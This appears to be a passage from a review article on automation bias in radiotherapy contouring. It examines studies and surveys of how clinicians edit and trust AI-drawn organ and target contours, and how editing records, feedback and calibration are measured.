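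The choice of measure also affects which changes a clinic notices. If a reviewer moved a third of a contour's surface outwards by 3 mm, the Dice coefficient between the draft and the edited version would be 0.98 for a sphere the size of a brain and 0.87 for a 9 cm³ sphere, about the size of a salivary gland. Surface Dice with a 2 mm tolerance would be between 0.6 and 0.7 for both. A department that tracked only Dice might not notice when its staff stopped correcting brain contours. *Detecting Automation Bias in Radiotherapy Contouring* (Gooding and Boukerroui, 2026) addresses the role of similarity measures in this kind of monitoring. A better measure makes a change in behaviour easier to see, but the department still has to find out whether the change was good.

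### Five RTTs at the Netherlands Cancer Institute

In *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use*, Simões, van der Velden and colleagues (2026) collected the auto-contours and approved contours of 195 head and neck cancer patients treated at the Netherlands Cancer Institute between January 2023 and June 2024. They compared four structures across the five radiation therapists (RTTs) with the most cases. The structures were the left parotid, the left submandibular gland (a salivary gland under the jaw), the oral cavity and the glottis, which contains the vocal cords.

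For each RTT and structure, the researchers chose the least edited contour, the most edited one and one from the middle. All five RTTs then blindly marked each contour as clinically acceptable or not. Each rater's marks for a set of three contours add up to a score between 0 and 3.

RTT5 edited the left parotid significantly less than the others and received the lowest scores for it, averaging 2.2. RTT3 edited the oral cavity more than the others and also averaged 2.2. RTT2, whose edits to the submandibular gland varied a lot across its surface, had the lowest scores of all, averaging 1.8. RTT1's work was the most acceptable on every structure, averaging 2.8 to 3.0.

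Simões and colleagues conclude that both too little and too much editing were associated with lower acceptability. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The finding about light editing comes from one person's parotid contours, and the finding about heavy editing from another person's oral cavity contours. A score of 2.2 could also reflect a single unpopular contour, because the average would be 2.2 if four of the five raters rejected one contour and everyone accepted the other two.

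Even so, the result gives managers reason to be cautious about judging staff by how much they edit. A department could have praised RTT3's heavy editing as diligence or RTT5's light editing as efficiency, but their colleagues were less impressed with both.

Each RTT rated everyone's contours, including their own, so the design could also show whether the RTTs judged their own work as their colleagues did. The average scores don't show this because they appear to combine each RTT's self-ratings with the ratings from the other four. RTT4 consistently rated colleagues' contours lower and felt uncertain about several cases. That might mean that RTT4 was harder on colleagues' work than on their own, or only that RTT4 was the strictest of the five. In a questionnaire, RTT4 confirmed being critical and described relying on clinical information, such as the tumour's location, when in doubt.

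Answering the question would require comparing how often each RTT accepted their own 12 contours with how often their colleagues accepted the same ones. If an RTT accepted 11 and each colleague accepted about 8, that RTT probably overrated their own work. But this would measure a judgement made later, in a study, not how sure the RTT felt when approving the contour for a patient. Five people who work in the same department may also share bad habits and accept the same errors.

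### A radiographer who began to edit more

*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, a conference poster by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, reports on four radiographers at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus who edited organ contours for more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. It compares these routine edits with those staff had made during commissioning, when the centre was testing the software.

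In routine use, the radiographers edited 13 of the 14 structures less than staff had during commissioning. Only one of the four radiographers still made corrections to the brain similar to those at commissioning. Doolan and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, especially where editing keeps falling over time.

A drop in editing after commissioning could be a sign of overconfidence, but people who are testing a new product may also correct every small flaw at first and then learn which flaws don't matter. Clinicians in the rectal cancer experiment by Maruccio and colleagues also edited far less in their second session. The Royal College of Radiologists advises clinicians to edit only where the change would affect the plan, so a department that follows this advice should expect less editing after commissioning.

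In July 2024, the researchers showed the radiographers the interim results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer's average surface Dice against the software's contours fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The share of the surface that this radiographer moved by more than the tolerance therefore rose from about 5% to about a third. Doolan and colleagues suggest that the feedback had reduced automation bias.

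The feedback changed what this radiographer did, but that doesn't show that the contours got better. Someone who learns that they edit less than their colleagues can start editing more, whether or not the contours need it. If a third of the surface did need moving, the radiographer had probably been approving poor contours for months. Otherwise, the extra edits wasted time and may have made good contours worse, as the low ratings for the heavily edited oral cavities in the Netherlands suggest. Ten days is also a short period, so a few patients with unusual anatomy could have lowered the average.

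The centre could have checked this by asking an expert to independently outline the same organs in a sample of patients from before and after the feedback. If the radiographer's contours had moved closer to the expert's, the extra editing would have been worthwhile. Without a check like this, a department that gives staff feedback on their editing rates risks teaching them to make the expected number of edits.

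Two people from Inpictura helped carry out both the Dutch and the Cypriot studies, which used the company's monitoring program. The company benefits if hospitals believe that editing records reveal automation bias, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

Most of this monitoring covers organs, where errors usually matter less. *Developing an in-house target AI contouring model for craniospinal patients* (Ingram, Sitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Christie hospital in Manchester that draws a target, the region around the brain and spinal cord. The team tracks the difference between the draft and the approved target, and plans to follow each clinician separately to help spot automation bias. In their prospective study, contouring by hand took 91 minutes on average, and starting from the AI's draft cut this by about 25%. The clinicians were evidently still spending about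 an hour on each case, so they weren't simply approving the drafts.

Tracking individual consultants will be slow, though. The hospital had used the model for 38 patients. If the five consultants in the prospective study had shared them equally, each would have had seven or eight, and one unusual spine could noticeably change a consultant's average.

### Thirteen physicians correcting the same scans

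Unlike the editing records, the bladder cancer study by Guberina and colleagues provides a reasonably firm idea of where the border should have been. It also tested the same physicians on different draft contours for the same scan.

The bladder changes shape as it fills, so at the treatment session software transfers the target contour from an earlier scan to a new one. The researchers transferred the contour between pairs of saved scans from the same session in three ways. Two algorithms stretched it to fit the new anatomy, using AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum, and a third method copied it unchanged.

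Thirteen physicians corrected the drafts in three sessions over three months. They had up to 100 minutes for ten scans and didn't know which method had produced each draft. The researchers measured the results on 13 small patches of the target's surface where the two stretching algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as bone, so the researchers could work out where the border belonged.

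On average, about 70% of a draft's error remained after a physician corrected it, so a border that started 10 mm out would typically end about 7 mm out. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the draft that began further from the correct position also ended further from it after the same physician had corrected both. This second result is less useful because it would also occur if physicians reliably removed 90% of every error, since a larger error would still leave a larger remainder.

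The physicians changed the worse draft more than the better one in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually not enough. The best physician left 43% of the error, while another left essentially all of it. Physicians with less than two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points more of the error than their more experienced colleagues, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

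Case difficulty can't explain why the worse draft led to the worse result, since the scan and the physician were the same. It probably helps explain why so much error remained. Scans from a treatment machine are often unclear, and a physician who can barely see a border should give the draft some weight. If the physician's errors are independent of the draft's and typically about one and a half times as large, the most accurate result comes from giving the draft 70% of the weight, which keeps 70% of its error.

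The physicians might well have thought the drafts needed little correction. The researchers had selected the places where the two stretching algorithms differed most, and over the rest of the surface the algorithms typically differed by less than 2 mm. So part of the undercorrection may have been a sensible response to drafts that were usually right. But one physician removed more than half of the error from the same scans, which suggests that the scans contained more information than most of the physicians used. Some may also have run out of patience, since each scan took ten minutes on average.

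Guberina and colleagues call the effect automation bias. Anchoring fits just as well, because the study didn't test whether physicians would have corrected the same contour more freely if they had believed a colleague drew it. The study also had no group that drew the target from scratch, so it can't show whether these physicians would have been more accurate without a draft.

Having more people review the draft might not help much. Merging all 13 physicians' corrected contours into a consensus still left about 62% of the error, which was not clearly better than the individual average. This is a problem for peer review if every colleague starts from the same draft, and for studies that build their reference contours from edited drafts.

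The harm depended on the safety margin. With a 3 mm margin, tissue missed by the algorithm that usually performed worse received too little dose in 38% of the test patches before correction and 23% after it. The rate after correction was 15% with a 5 mm margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. The missed pieces were small, typically 1.4% of the target. Errors that fall in different places from day to day would partly even out over a course of treatment, but errors that recur in the same place would not.

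The researchers did not ask the physicians how sure they were, so it isn't clear whether the physician who left the errors almost untouched trusted the borders or didn't know where they belonged.

### Confidence by organ

Surveys have asked radiotherapy staff about confidence, but usually about drawing contours or about the software. Turchan, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, surveyed 297 people in early 2019, nearly all of them medical physicists or dosimetrists. Those who contoured organs as part of their job rated their confidence in drawing each of 33 organs accurately:

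| Median confidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (extremely confident) | Bladder, kidney, lung, spinal cord, heart |
| 2 (quite confident) | Parotid, brainstem, small bowel, large bowel |
| 3 (moderately confident) | Duodenum, ovary, brachial plexus (nerves running to the arm) |

The order makes sense, because large organs with clear edges come first and thin nerves come last. It suggests that staff have a fair idea of which organs are hard, but not that their level of confidence is right. Turchan and colleagues cite a clinical trial whose central reviewers found that the small bowel contours were wrong 60% of the time and the large bowel contours 45% of the time. The survey's respondents were "quite" confident about both organs. Different people drew the trial's contours, so this doesn't prove that the respondents were overconfident, but it is a good reason to test them.

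Respondents who had some training in contouring organs were more confident than those who had none, but the survey did not measure whether they were also better at it. Two thirds of those who contoured organs rarely or never used automated tools, so their answers provide little evidence about how clinicians check automated contours.

The survey's respondents were only moderately confident that doctors, who were supposed to check these organ contours, did so thoroughly. Only 19% reported a formal process for this review. Where there was no formal process, 20% said that doctors rarely or never reviewed the contours. Respondents from clinics with a formal process were also more likely to report catching serious organ errors before treatment started (35%, compared with 16%). These are the opinions of people whose work the doctors were checking, and only about 4% of those invited took part. If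 they are even roughly right, there was often no careful review for a doctor's confidence to affect.

### How often do contours need correcting?

Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025), in *Contouring in transition*, surveyed 163 professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, nine tenths of them physicians. They asked the 107 who used auto-contouring in routine practice how often they could accept an organ contour without correcting it:

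| Share of auto-contours acceptable without correction | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 80–100% | 11.2% |
| 61–80% | 27.1% |
| 41–60% | 26.2% |
| About 20% (four in five need correction) | 16.8% |

Some of these respondents said they corrected most contours, and others said they corrected very few. Vorbach and colleagues found no significant difference between the main software products or between specialists and trainees, but the groups were small, so real differences could have gone unnoticed. Some respondents probably treat harder cases, but part of the variation may also come from the reviewers' own standards. The survey can't show whose standard is right, and respondents' estimates may not match what they do. A hospital with editing records could easily compare its clinicians' estimates with their actual edits.

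Among users, 92% found the software helpful and 88% did not consider it dangerous in principle. These answers reflect users' trust in the software but don't measure how well they find its mistakes.

British oncologists were also optimistic, but less so about safety. In *Artificial intelligence for radiotherapy auto-contouring*, a survey published in 2023, Hindocha, Zucker and colleagues found that 78% of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on radiotherapy, while 49% expected it to reduce risk for patients. Respondents also wanted urgent guidance and training on using AI safely, which suggests they were not sure they already knew how.

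Young French oncologists were more guarded about the software itself. In *Excitement and Concerns of Young Radiation Oncologists over Automatic Segmentation*, Bourbonne, Laville and colleagues (2023) surveyed 117 people, mostly trainees, who had to answer to register for a webinar. About half rated their confidence in AI contours as 3 on a five-point scale, and only 6% rated it 5. They had good reason to be cautious, since 41% of those whose centres had the software had seen plainly aberrant contours, such as an organ in the wrong place, and 11% had seen it confuse left and right.

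About 80% of the French respondents thought auto-contouring improved the quality of contours, mainly because it was faster and more consistent, but only 31% thought it made contours more accurate.

None of these surveys measured calibration, because they didn't record how sure clinicians were of individual decisions or whether those decisions were right.

### Worries about trainees

Many clinicians believe auto-contouring will weaken trainees' skills. In the German-language survey, 47% agreed that it would harm trainees' understanding of cross-sectional anatomy, the knowledge needed to recognise organs on a scan. Physicists were more worried than physicians. In the French survey, 54% thought auto-contouring could harm training, and 31% would limit trainees' access to it. Most of those respondents were trainees, so some would accept slower work to learn.

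Bourbonne and colleagues describe the fear that doctors who never learn anatomy by drawing it will be unable to correct the software and will end up trusting it blindly. The bladder results partly fit this fear, because the least experienced physicians left the most error in place. But those physicians had done less contouring, and the study did not compare people who had learned by hand with people who had learned using software.

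The surveys can't fill that gap, because they recorded what people expected to happen to trainees and did not test any trainees. Older clinicians may be right in what they expect, or they may overvalue the way they learned.

### Interviews at five English cancer centres

*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how staff see their own role. It reports interviews with 32 people at five regional cancer centres in England: 15 radiographers and dosimetrists, 9 clinical scientists and 8 oncologists. All five centres had been auto-contouring organs for at least a year.

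Staff were overwhelmingly positive about the auto-contouring software, and one oncologist said they could no longer do without it. According to King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026), a summary of the research, a clinical scientist recalled that drawing the organs by hand took half an hour to two hours per patient. The software produced a first draft in five or ten minutes, which staff still corrected.

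The interviewees repeatedly pointed out that the software makes basic mistakes, particularly when a patient's anatomy or the local protocol differs from what it was built for. They took these mistakes as confirmation that their expertise was still necessary. Somebody does have to check the software's work, but the interviewees can only remember the mistakes they caught, so a reviewer who misses half of the errors could still feel competent.

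One oncologist said, "I don't think our expertise is drawing around lumps and bumps." This view is understandable, but checking a contour takes much of the same anatomical knowledge as drawing one. An oncologist who holds it may still be very good at checking contours, though perhaps not after ten years without drawing any.

A few of the junior staff in these centres had only ever contoured with AI. Unlike interviews, a test with planted errors could show whether they catch fewer errors than colleagues who learned by hand, and whether they feel just as sure of themselves.
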